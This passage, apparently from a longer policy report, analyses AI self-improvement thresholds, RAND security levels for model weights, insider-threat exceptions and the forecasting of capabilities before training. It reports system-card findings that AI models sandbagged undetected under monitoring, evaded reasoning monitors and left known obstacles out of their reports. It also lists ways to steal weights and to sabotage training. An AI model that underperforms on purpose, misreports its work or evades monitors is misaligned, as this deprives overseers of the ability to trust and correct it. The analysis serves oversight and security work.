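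OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). Yet The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the post-training (the work that follows pretraining) for Luna, the smallest of the three. A researcher gave Sol a fairly loose prompt, with instructions about training settings, the choice of chips, and launching and checking the run. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said that a team of senior researchers might previously have worked on this. Sol also scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of AI research.

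The two judgements can both be right, even though a model that can do a senior team's work sounds more impressive than a mid-career assistant. The High level depends on how much a model helps every researcher day to day, while the Luna run was one success that OpenAI chose to present. Still, someone could have made a reasonable case for rating Sol as High. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

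On 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the first model with that rating that it had released outside the company. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol fell short. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached High earlier. Mowshowitz lists the tests behind the rating:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
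| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing one, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a machine-learning model from competition data, which OpenAI scores on examples held back from training |

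OpenAI uses the first two tests as an initial stage and the other three as a second. In every test, someone has already chosen the problem and decided how to score the answer. The tests therefore provide a lot of evidence about whether a model can do a research engineer's work, which is what the High level describes, but much less about whether it could run a research programme, which is what matters for Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on tests for Critical biological abilities, but its self-improvement chapter lists a section on tests only for High.

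Mowshowitz thinks the five tests are incomplete but good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience using the model. He was struck by the jump in the NanoGPT score, which he takes as a sign that models can go very quickly from helping little with a task to helping a great deal.

Test scores could be too low. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. These findings don't show that either model held back on AI research tests, but they do mean that a low score on its own is weak evidence that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI's experience of the model in real research should count for more.

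The same system card for GPT-6.2 contains mild evidence about sabotage. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Neither finding shows a model trying to corrupt its successors. But a research assistant that leaves out known problems can mislead a company whatever its motives, and the company may build the mistake into its next model. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misalignment and strengthened the containment of internal training and testing. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for these steps but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most.

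### Do computing power and human judgement limit the loop?

A sceptic can accept that models are excellent research assistants and still doubt that they will cause runaway acceleration. Experiments need chips, and a thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips would still have to wait to use them. Turing Post adds that choosing worthwhile problems and reliably checking the results remain difficult. If people have to do both, they will limit how fast the research can go.

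Suppose, for example, that in 2024 30% of the time needed for an improvement went on waiting for computers, and 70% on work that AI can speed up. Even if AI did that work instantly, progress would be only 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast. In general, if AI can't shorten a fraction *f* of the original time, progress can be at most 1/*f* times as fast.

This limit makes a fivefold speed-up much harder to reach than a twofold one. Even if the accelerated work took no time at all, a company would have to accelerate 80% of the original process to reach five times the 2024 pace, and half of it to double the pace. If the sceptic is right that computing power caps the acceleration at about three times, AI research could pass Anthropic's threshold and never meet OpenAI's lagging indicator. The company would still make about three years of progress every year. People who doubt a runaway loop will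 happen therefore still have reason to worry about the speed of progress, and good reason to want a threshold below five times.

A model can also raise the limit by designing better experiments, so that fewer are needed. If this halved all the waiting time in the example, from 30% to 15%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 3.3 times to about 6.7. That may be too optimistic, since the largest training runs would still take a long time, though faster software and more chips would help with those. However, Turing Post notes that easier programming makes previously impractical experiments worthwhile, so a company may have more experiments competing for its chips.

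Human judgement is a different kind of limit because a company can choose to remove it. Suppose people can properly check ten research results a day and the models produce 100. The company could leave the other 90 unused, which would be hard in a close race, or let other models check them. That would speed up the loop but remove the people most likely to notice sabotage. The sceptic is right that human review slows research down, and this is part of the case for requiring review before research done by AI is used in a new model.

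The sceptical view already allows that models are getting better at well-defined tasks, so higher benchmark scores wouldn't refute it. A better test is whether the time between comparable improvements keeps shrinking while computing power grows no faster than before. OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen faster, which may be an early sign of this, although pretraining is only one stage of training. It would also count against the sceptical view if companies let models choose entire research projects and those projects led to better full-sized models than projects chosen by people. If models instead keep improving on tests like OpenAI's five while each new generation takes as long as the last, the sceptics will have been right about the feedback loop.

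## How strong must security be, and is it ready before the models that need it?

OpenAI and Google both call for stronger security as a model gets better at AI research. Security loses more than other safeguards do when it is introduced late. A developer that finds its filters too weak can tighten them, and every later request will pass through the new ones. But if it tightens security only after training, the weights may already be in several badly protected places, such as backups or the machines of a team that tested an early version. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data as one way a thief can bypass a security system altogether. A company that upgrades late has to find every old copy, and it still can't be sure that nobody took one.

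Besides new software, the higher levels require changes to facilities, hardware and working habits. For SL4, a company may have to change how it sets up its data centres. Parts of SL5 did not exist when RAND published its study in 2024, including specialised hardware for serving a model to customers at that level of protection. Staff who are used to talking freely about their work and installing whatever software they need have to stop doing both.

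### How thieves could get the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and used their judgements to score how feasible each of its 38 methods of theft would be for attackers of different strengths. The methods fall into nine groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about |
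| Using someone's credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | Planting a hidden weakness in the software that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the security system | Finding a less protected copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | Sending the model a prompt that makes its computer run the attacker's code |
| Getting at closed networks | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
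| Physical access | Hiding a device in the building, or breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | Tampering with software that the company's programmers build on |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or blackmailing an employee, or getting an agent hired |

The experts thought eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for everyone below the level of a capable state. A company can therefore reach SL3 without defending against those eight. Most of the others require far less capability. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, started on an employee's own computer, through a flaw in media software for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

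Strength against one group of attacks doesn't make up for weakness against another. A company with excellent software security can still have its model weights stolen if an administrator takes bribes.

The scores are least reliable for states, the attackers who matter most. RAND's experts agreed much less about states than about criminals, and several national security specialists said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates of the danger based on public cases will therefore tend to be too low.

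AI has also changed what attackers can do since 2024. RAND included extra layers of defence in SL4 partly because states have large stocks of "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker hasn't found yet. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes how Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. A criminal group with a similar model might be able to do what RAND expected only of a state. RAND defines its levels by the attackers they keep out, so a company with every measure on the 2024 list for SL3 could no longer be at that level.

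Defenders can use the same models, and Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could repair important software first. But defenders have to fix the flaws and install the repairs everywhere, because a thief may need only one flaw that somebody missed.

### What each level takes

RAND's list of measures grows quickly from level to level. These are some of the main additions:

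| Level | Protecting the weights | Staff and organisation | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Keep them only on servers, and track every copy | Regular training, outside reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Let people use them only through software that makes copying difficult | Far fewer people with access, a programme against insider threats | 2 |
| SL4 | Limit in hardware how fast data can leave, and protect weights while chips are using them | Occasional tests of employees' integrity, vetting of investors | 4 |
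| SL5 | Isolate them completely from other networks | Supervise everyone who enters, and buy only from extremely reliable suppliers | 8 |

The experts argued most about measures that interfere with work, such as limits on outgoing data. Suppose a model's weights take up 5 terabytes (an invented figure, though RAND says frontier models reach terabytes). Over a gigabyte-per-second connection, a thief could copy them in about 83 minutes. If the hardware limits outgoing data to a megabyte per second, the same theft takes about 58 days, which gives the company a good chance of noticing.

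A megabyte a second is still well over 100,000 words of text, so the limit need not affect people who are chatting with the model. It would hinder a researcher who wants to export detailed records of the model's internal activity, because these can be enormous. It also wouldn't stop someone from walking out with a disk. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were incredibly useful and would disrupt little work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use. Both views are plausible, depending on what the company's staff need to export.

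RAND's experts agreed much more about confidential computing, which keeps data protected even while a processor is working on it. They overwhelmingly saw it as the next big step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for large-scale use with AI models.

### Which level goes with which ability?

Google ties its thresholds to RAND's scale more directly than OpenAI or Anthropic does. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a minimum level for each threshold, with the highest for AI research. It updated its framework that September, and iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that level 4 applied to models able to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI.

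| Policy | Ability | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | Severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons | Level 2+, recommended |
| Google, September 2025 | Substantially accelerates AI research | About SL3, recommended |
| Google, September 2025 | Automates the work of a research team | About SL4, recommended |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | OpenAI's own "High" standard |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | A standard still to be written |
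| Anthropic, May 2025 | Helps people with basic training make known weapons | ASL-3, against most attackers but not states |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Dramatically accelerates AI progress | ASL-4, against states, with details to follow |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Most serious abilities | ASL-3 measures for itself, about SL4 recommended to the industry |

OpenAI's High standard lists sensible protections but doesn't specify which attackers they should keep out, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI meets the standard. The protections look closer to SL2 than to SL3.

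According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the changes, the newer Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. SL3 is meant to stop roughly the same people, but Google might require fewer measures for 2+ than RAND lists for SL3, so the two may not be equally effective. Still, 2+ is aimed at the right attackers. A terrorist group is the most likely to steal a model that helps beginners make biological weapons, since a major state has its own biologists.

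SL4 is harder to justify as the level for a model that can automate AI research. RAND designed it to defend against the leading states' standard operations and reserved SL5 for their top priorities. A model that could put its owner ahead in AI would surely be a top priority. By RAND's definitions, then, Google and Anthropic recommend security one level too low for the model that a state would most want to steal. Even if nobody knows how to build SL5 yet, they should say that SL5 is the right level and that the industry can't reach it, rather than recommend SL4.

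Anthropic's advice to the industry goes further on insider threats. Mowshowitz notes that it asks companies to protect their models from everyone inside the company, including the chief executive. He also points out that Anthropic describes these measures as what it would take to keep people safe, so if it does less itself, it is by its own account not doing enough.

### Which insiders must the security keep out?

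Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024, seven months before it activated the standard. The plans listed 17 groups of controls, many of them already in place. Employees would get only temporary access to the model weights, and only with a colleague's approval. Their computers would run only approved software. The company would also search its offices for listening devices and set up decoys, including fake model weights, to catch intruders.

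The standard was meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. At first, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders", whether or not a state was involved. The term covers people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model that needed the standard.

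Critics objected that the exception probably covers many people. It also weakens protection against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account can do whatever the employee can. RAND similarly says that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them. Critics also suspected that Anthropic changed the wording because it could not meet the original requirement in time.

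Anthropic called the change a minor revision. In its defence, a company can try to stop an attacker without promising to succeed, and the controls Anthropic had planned would hinder a dishonest researcher too. It is also very difficult to let people work on a model while keeping it highly protected against all of them, and a company is more honest if it says so in its standard than if it ignores the problem.

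That argument is a decent defense of the exception, but it doesn't do much to justify the timing. Anthropic had promised to have the security in place before releasing a model that needed it, and it changed the definition of that security days before the deadline. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have met the earlier definition. Outsiders would have had much less reason for suspicion if Anthropic had made the same change in October 2024, along with the list of controls.

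Anthropic has since taken the insider threat more seriously, at least in writing. Mowshowitz reads version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, as requiring security to protect against insiders. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that when the company filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, it warned investors that people might get hired under a false identity and that outsiders might pressure employees into sharing secrets.

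### Was Anthropic meeting its own standard?

In a separate dispute, one critic argued that Anthropic was not meeting the ASL-3 standard even after the change, because many people, including executives, at the other companies whose computers run its models had both a motive and an opportunity to take the weights. Some of these companies also compete with Anthropic in AI.

Karnofsky answered that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was highly protected against everyone the standard covers. He took this to include employees of partner companies who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He thought Anthropic was broadly following the wording and spirit of the standard. He added that leaving someone out of the standard did not mean Anthropic would consider a theft by that person unimportant. He also said that the decision wasn't his and that he didn't know all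 the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

The critic accepted some of this but doubted that Anthropic was so well protected. The critic assumed that most data centre managers and executives at the partners had no authorised access. If so, the standard covered them, and Anthropic had to be able to stop them. The critic still thought hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, could get at the weights. Some of them clearly worked outside Anthropic and had different interests, and ordinary readers of the policy would not have expected it to class them as sophisticated insiders.

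Much of the disagreement depends on who at the partner companies has authorised access, which neither side could establish in public. If top executives have it, the standard leaves out the people with perhaps the strongest commercial reason to take a look. If only a handful of engineers have it, the standard covers the executives, and Karnofsky is right only if Anthropic's controls would stop the executives. An independent auditor could check both points without publishing anything that would help a thief. Until one does, the public has only a well-informed employee's impression and a plausible worry to weigh against it.

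### Are companies on course to keep states out?

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish estimated that most leading AI companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities. He thought companies would need SL5, which might take five years of research and could cost about a third of an AI company's budget. He called the budget figure a guess.

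The estimate of current security is also an old guess. Anthropic's security team had grown from two people working part-time in 2022 to a few dozen by the time he spoke, and both Anthropic and Google have raised their standards since. But neither ASL-3 nor level 2+ is intended to stop a state that makes the company a priority. If the five years had started in February 2024, SL5 would arrive in early 2029. In November 2026, before that date, OpenAI released a model that it rated High for self-improvement.

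Ladish gives examples of why money and motivation may not be enough. The United States had strong reasons to protect the designs of its F-35 fighter, but China got many of them, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and moving from there into other systems. An AI company also depends on chipmakers, data centres and a lot of software written by others. Lapsus$, a hacking group that he only half-jokingly described as teenagers, stole data from the chipmaker Nvidia mainly by deceiving people.

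Ladish thinks companies have good commercial reasons to reach SL3 and possibly SL4, but not SL5. A company that spends a third of its budget on security will fall behind one that doesn't, even though everybody would be safer if all companies did. Mutual promises are hard to rely on, because a company can't easily prove how secure it is, and its rivals will suspect it of cutting corners. He therefore wants governments to contribute money and expertise, though he recognises that their involvement has dangers too. He is more optimistic about the technical side, and calls this one of the most tractable problems in AI safety.

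Security short of SL5 is still useful. A state that stole a very dangerous model would probably try to keep it from terrorists and from its own enemies, whereas a model stolen by a criminal group could spread much further. Reaching SL3 would prevent many thefts by criminal groups, even if the most capable states could still get in.

### How much would strong security slow research?

The main objection to SL4 and SL5 is that researchers would get much less done. They would wait for permission to run experiments or use new tools, see fewer results from other teams, and have fewer colleagues to discuss their ideas with. If an experiment takes two days and approval adds another, a researcher who needs each result before planning the next experiment will run a third fewer experiments.

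Safety research might suffer even more than other work. Much of it involves experiments on the newest model, such as looking for ways past its monitoring, which many people need access to run. Researchers who study a model's inner workings may need to export data that reveals much about the weights. A company could also have to restrict its use of the latest models as research assistants, just as they become most useful.

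RAND says that a company can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity by building interfaces that let people work with a model but not copy it. Anthropic planned such tools in 2024. They will suit some research better than others, and a company has to build them before it restricts access to the weights, or its staff will demand exceptions for the first months.

The objection is strong against imposing SL5 on one company at short notice, but weaker against asking all companies to prepare for it. It also depends on slower progress being bad, and people who worry about AI speeding up its own development might welcome a delay, provided that less careful companies were delayed too. A company acting alone would be at a real disadvantage, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its share prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue,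 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

AI could do some of the security work, for example by finding flaws in code. This suggests that companies that can't do everything at once should start with buildings, hardware and habits, where AI will not speed up the work much, and leave more of the software until better models can help.

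### Anthropic's security work in late 2026

Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month so it could first improve protection against theft of its weights and other secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described what seems to be the same delay. He said pretraining had moved from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned.

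Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports what the company was doing with the time:

- It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and planned to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods.
- It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
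- It was replacing software from other suppliers with its own, which Claude was helping to write.
- It was moving more than 100 additional employees to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, after dozens who had moved earlier.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that the number of flaws was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. If so, other companies have thousands of similar flaws, whether or not they have looked for them. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws were serious. Still, Anthropic had been keeping very capable models on systems with a great many weaknesses while it considered itself highly protected against most attackers. It could have been right about that protection if few of the flaws offered a way to the weights.

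Restricted clusters fit RAND's advice to keep weights in a small number of closely watched places. How much they help depends on details such as whether they connect to outside networks and who can approve exceptions. Replacing outside software also follows RAND's advice that a company at SL5 use only software that it or an extremely reliable supplier has written. But a private replacement has hardly any users to notice its faults, whereas thousands of organisations have used the popular packages for years and reported problems. Anthropic is relying on AI to find the faults in its replacements instead. The 18,000 repairs make it more believable that AI can do this than it would have been in 2024.

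*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders can't check any of this, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start. The post accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Its objection about readiness matters more. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, but being satisfied is not the same as reaching a Security Level, and no outside body has to agree.

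Six weeks is long enough to repair software, move staff and finish clusters already under way, but far too short to design a new data centre or chip. The delay can therefore bring Anthropic closer to the security it had been building towards. It can't provide protection against the most capable states unless most of that work was already done. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and the company's existing models still needed protecting.

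### What guarding the weights can't prevent

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A copier can do this without access to the weights, using a large number of answers, which the developer sells to anyone with an account. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert, industrial-scale campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. These campaigns let a company imitate a leading model's abilities with a fraction of the time and money. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Zhipu copied the hacking abilities of leading US models in this way, and that distilled models have been released without safeguards to match their abilities.

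RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, and at SL3 it recommends limiting how many answers one set of login details can obtain. Someone with thousands of false accounts can get round that limit. Anthropic reports early evidence that its newer defences have cut the data collected by about 90 to 99 percent, which means a copier would need 10 to 100 times as many attempts to collect the same amount. However, Anthropic is measuring its own success, and it can't count the campaigns it fails to detect.

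A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist, but someone who wants to distill the model usually has to wait until outsiders can use it. Developers can therefore add defences against distillation later, with the other protections for release. A company that keeps a model for internal use avoids most of the risk of distillation, but it still needs to guard the weights just as closely.

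Sabotage is a third problem, because strict limits on what leaves a network do little to stop tampering. Training uses enormous amounts of outside data, so an attacker could poison that data, or corrupt the model's monitoring software, without stealing a copy of the model. RAND's study did not cover tampering, so even a company at SL5 would need separate checks on its data and code before training starts.

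## Can developers tell before training that a model will need stronger safeguards?

A developer can't test a model before training it, so if safeguards must be ready before training starts, the developer has to forecast whether the model will need them. Safeguards that take longer to prepare require earlier forecasts. A few months' notice might be enough for a new request filter, but a developer needs several years' notice to prepare a data centre that could keep out a powerful state.

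Developers can predict quite accurately how well a planned model will predict text, but they are much worse at predicting which dangerous abilities will come with that skill. Rules that require safeguards before training depend on predicting those abilities.

### Predicting the loss

During pretraining, a model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for loss. The first model's perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

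Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. A common form of this "scaling law" is:

loss = floor + *A* ÷ *C*^*b*

Here *C* is computing power, and the floor is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict. Researchers find *A*, *b* and the floor by training small models and fitting a curve to the results. In an invented example, the floor is 0.5, and each tenfold increase in computing power removes a quarter of the loss above it. Three small models, each trained with ten times the computing power of the one before, have losses of 1.3, 1.1 and 0.95. The developer can then predict a loss of about 0.84 for a model with ten times more computing power than the third, before training it.

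Forecasting a model's capabilities from small training runs works only while the training method stays the same. Magic, an AI company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computing power, at a cost of roughly $500,000. A company can repeat its small runs whenever it changes its methods, but an outsider who knows only how much computing power the company plans to use can't, and could badly underestimate how capable the model will be.

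Developers can also learn little about a model's particular abilities from its loss. A forecast loss of 0.84, for example, doesn't show whether the model will be able to hack into a bank. Scores on individual tasks often don't follow a smooth curve as loss falls, and small changes to an experiment can alter the curve's shape.

### Extending the trend in test scores

Developers can also extrapolate the trend in models' capabilities directly, without using loss. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR first estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later estimate of about 3.5 months, based on models released in 2024 and 2025. If a developer's best model has a 10-hour horizon, the first trend implies a horizon of 33 hours a year later, and the second implies 108 hours.

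Models have tended to reach a given task length earlier than the slower trend predicted. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were each one to three months early. These errors are small, but they matter because they were all in the same direction.

Epoch AI found a similar break in its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before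 answering. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have missed this acceleration, because the trend contained no information about the training method behind reasoning models, which companies had barely begun to use.

The measurements are also very imprecise. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tasks gave little indication of where its ability ended. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

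Test scores can also exaggerate what a model can do at work. METR's *Notes*, a collection of its rougher research, reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half the code changes that passed a standard test. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. It finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026.

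If Naam is right, a company that extrapolates from test scores will often prepare too early for AI that automates research, since research is messy. His argument is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker's code only has to work once and doesn't have to meet a careful maintainer's standards.

### Testing the model while it trains

A developer can also test versions of the model saved during training. This catches surprises that no forecast made before training could, such as new data improving the model more than expected. But a version fresh from pretraining is poor at following instructions, so the developer has to train it further before the test is informative. Even then, the test can miss capabilities that a long run of reinforcement learning will add. OpenAI underestimated an unreleased model in 2026 despite having far more information about it than anybody has before training.

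Tests on intermediate versions of a model work well for deciding whether to continue a training run. However, the results come too late to inform a decision about building a new data centre, unless the company is willing to pause training until it is built.

### How much warning did Anthropic's margin give?

Anthropic's 2023 policy combined these methods. The company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold margin below the danger level, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. In 2024 it kept the fourfold interval, dropped the sixfold margin, and lengthened the three-month interval to six.

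Under the original figures, a test that came as late as possible would leave only a factor of 1.5 before the model became dangerous.

The length of the warning depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows tenfold a year from one model to the next, a factor of 1.5 gives about two months' warning and the full factor of six gives about nine. The warning is shorter if the model becomes dangerous at the end of a single three-month training run. Compute accumulates steadily during a run, so the last factor of 1.5 takes a third of the time, or one month, and the full factor of six takes two and a half months.

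Anthropic could have used its margin to know when to stop a run, as intended, but the margin could not have given it enough time to build security that takes a year. The company would have had to either start building before the test triggered or pause.

### Where should the warning level be?

A developer that wants to avoid the pause can work backwards from the time it needs:

warning level = danger level − rate of progress × (time to build safeguards + time between tests)

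The sum should include the time between tests because a model might cross the warning level the day after a test. If ability grows by doubling, the developer should count in doublings, so subtracting four doublings means dividing by 16.

In an invented example, a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 160 hours. The length of task that models can do doubles every four months, safeguards take 12 months to build, and the developer tests every four months. The developer therefore needs 16 months' notice, to cover the 12 months of building and up to four months between tests. Task length doubles four times in that period, a 16-fold increase, so the warning level is 160 ÷ 16, or 10 hours.

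If ability doubles every two months instead, it doubles eight times in the same 16 months, and the warning level falls to 160 ÷ 256 hours, or about 38 minutes. A developer that still uses a 10-hour warning level will have at most eight months before its model becomes dangerous, and only four if the test comes late. With a late test, it could have a dangerous model for eight months before its safeguards are finished. By then, its newest model could do tasks that take a person 2,560 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

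| Safeguards take | Tests every | Warning level if ability doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 months | 10 hours | 38 minutes |
| 12 months | 1 month | 17 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 3 months | 4 months | 48 hours | 14 hours |
| 3 months | 1 month | 80 hours | 40 hours |

More frequent testing helps most with safeguards that a company can build quickly, and hardly helps with the slowest ones. If SL5 security takes five years, the warning level at the slower pace is tasks of about nine seconds. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could already do tasks of about 30 seconds, so no test result could have served as the signal to start on SL5. A company that wants SL5 in time has to start based on how it expects the technology to develop, and decide later whether to finish.

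The rule also assumes that the developer knows what its model can do. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. If ability doubles every four months, the model's successors would reach 160 hours in about 15 months starting from the central estimate, five months from the top of the range, or 20 months from the bottom. A cautious developer would apply the rule using the top of the range.

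Interpreting the results also takes time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's 15 July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a warning level should trigger while the risk is still low. But nearly four months after 15 July, it was still uncertain whether the models had crossed the threshold. In the example above, four months is one doubling, so allowing for a delay that long would lower the warning level from 10 hours to 5.

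### What happens to a fixed margin when progress speeds up

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models (models after pretraining but before reinforcement learning) on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

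If OpenAI had set a warning level in 2025 at 0.022 above a loss it considered dangerous, it would have had a year's notice at the old pace. The same margin would give about seven weeks at the new pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from a model at 0.76, the company would need roughly three years to reach that range at the old pace and five or six months at the new one.

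There are good reasons to doubt that the new pace will last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of saved-up research at once. That would produce a sharp drop, followed by slower progress. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and only a smaller part to automation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. He also mentions concerns that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens might distort the comparison and, from Toby Ord, that the shape of the graph is an artefact.

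I find the catch-up explanation plausible, but a fixed margin based on the 2022–2025 trend would have been too small whether the faster progress came from automated research or a backlog of ordinary ideas. Companies should state their margins in months and convert them to test scores or loss again whenever the pace changes. They should base the conversion on the fastest pace they think reasonably likely, because the average of the past few years includes a long period of little progress.

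### Forecasts of AI's effect on AI research

Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this speedup at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company's models had improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

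In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. These forecasts may have been closer than they look. If AI caused just over half of the increase to 1.9, it contributed a speed-up of about 1.45 times. At the bottom of METR's range, its contribution would be about 1.25 times, which is within Greenblatt's forecast.

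Anthropic's estimates also rose quickly. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 in its documentation for a later Haiku model. The estimate rose to 1.9 when Anthropic included newer models it had not released. A forecaster who saw only public models could reasonably have concluded that the rate of progress hadn't changed, so companies are in a much better position to make these forecasts than anyone else.

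Outsiders can't fully check them either. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, but METR could share its main conclusions freely.

### Is perplexity a good yardstick?

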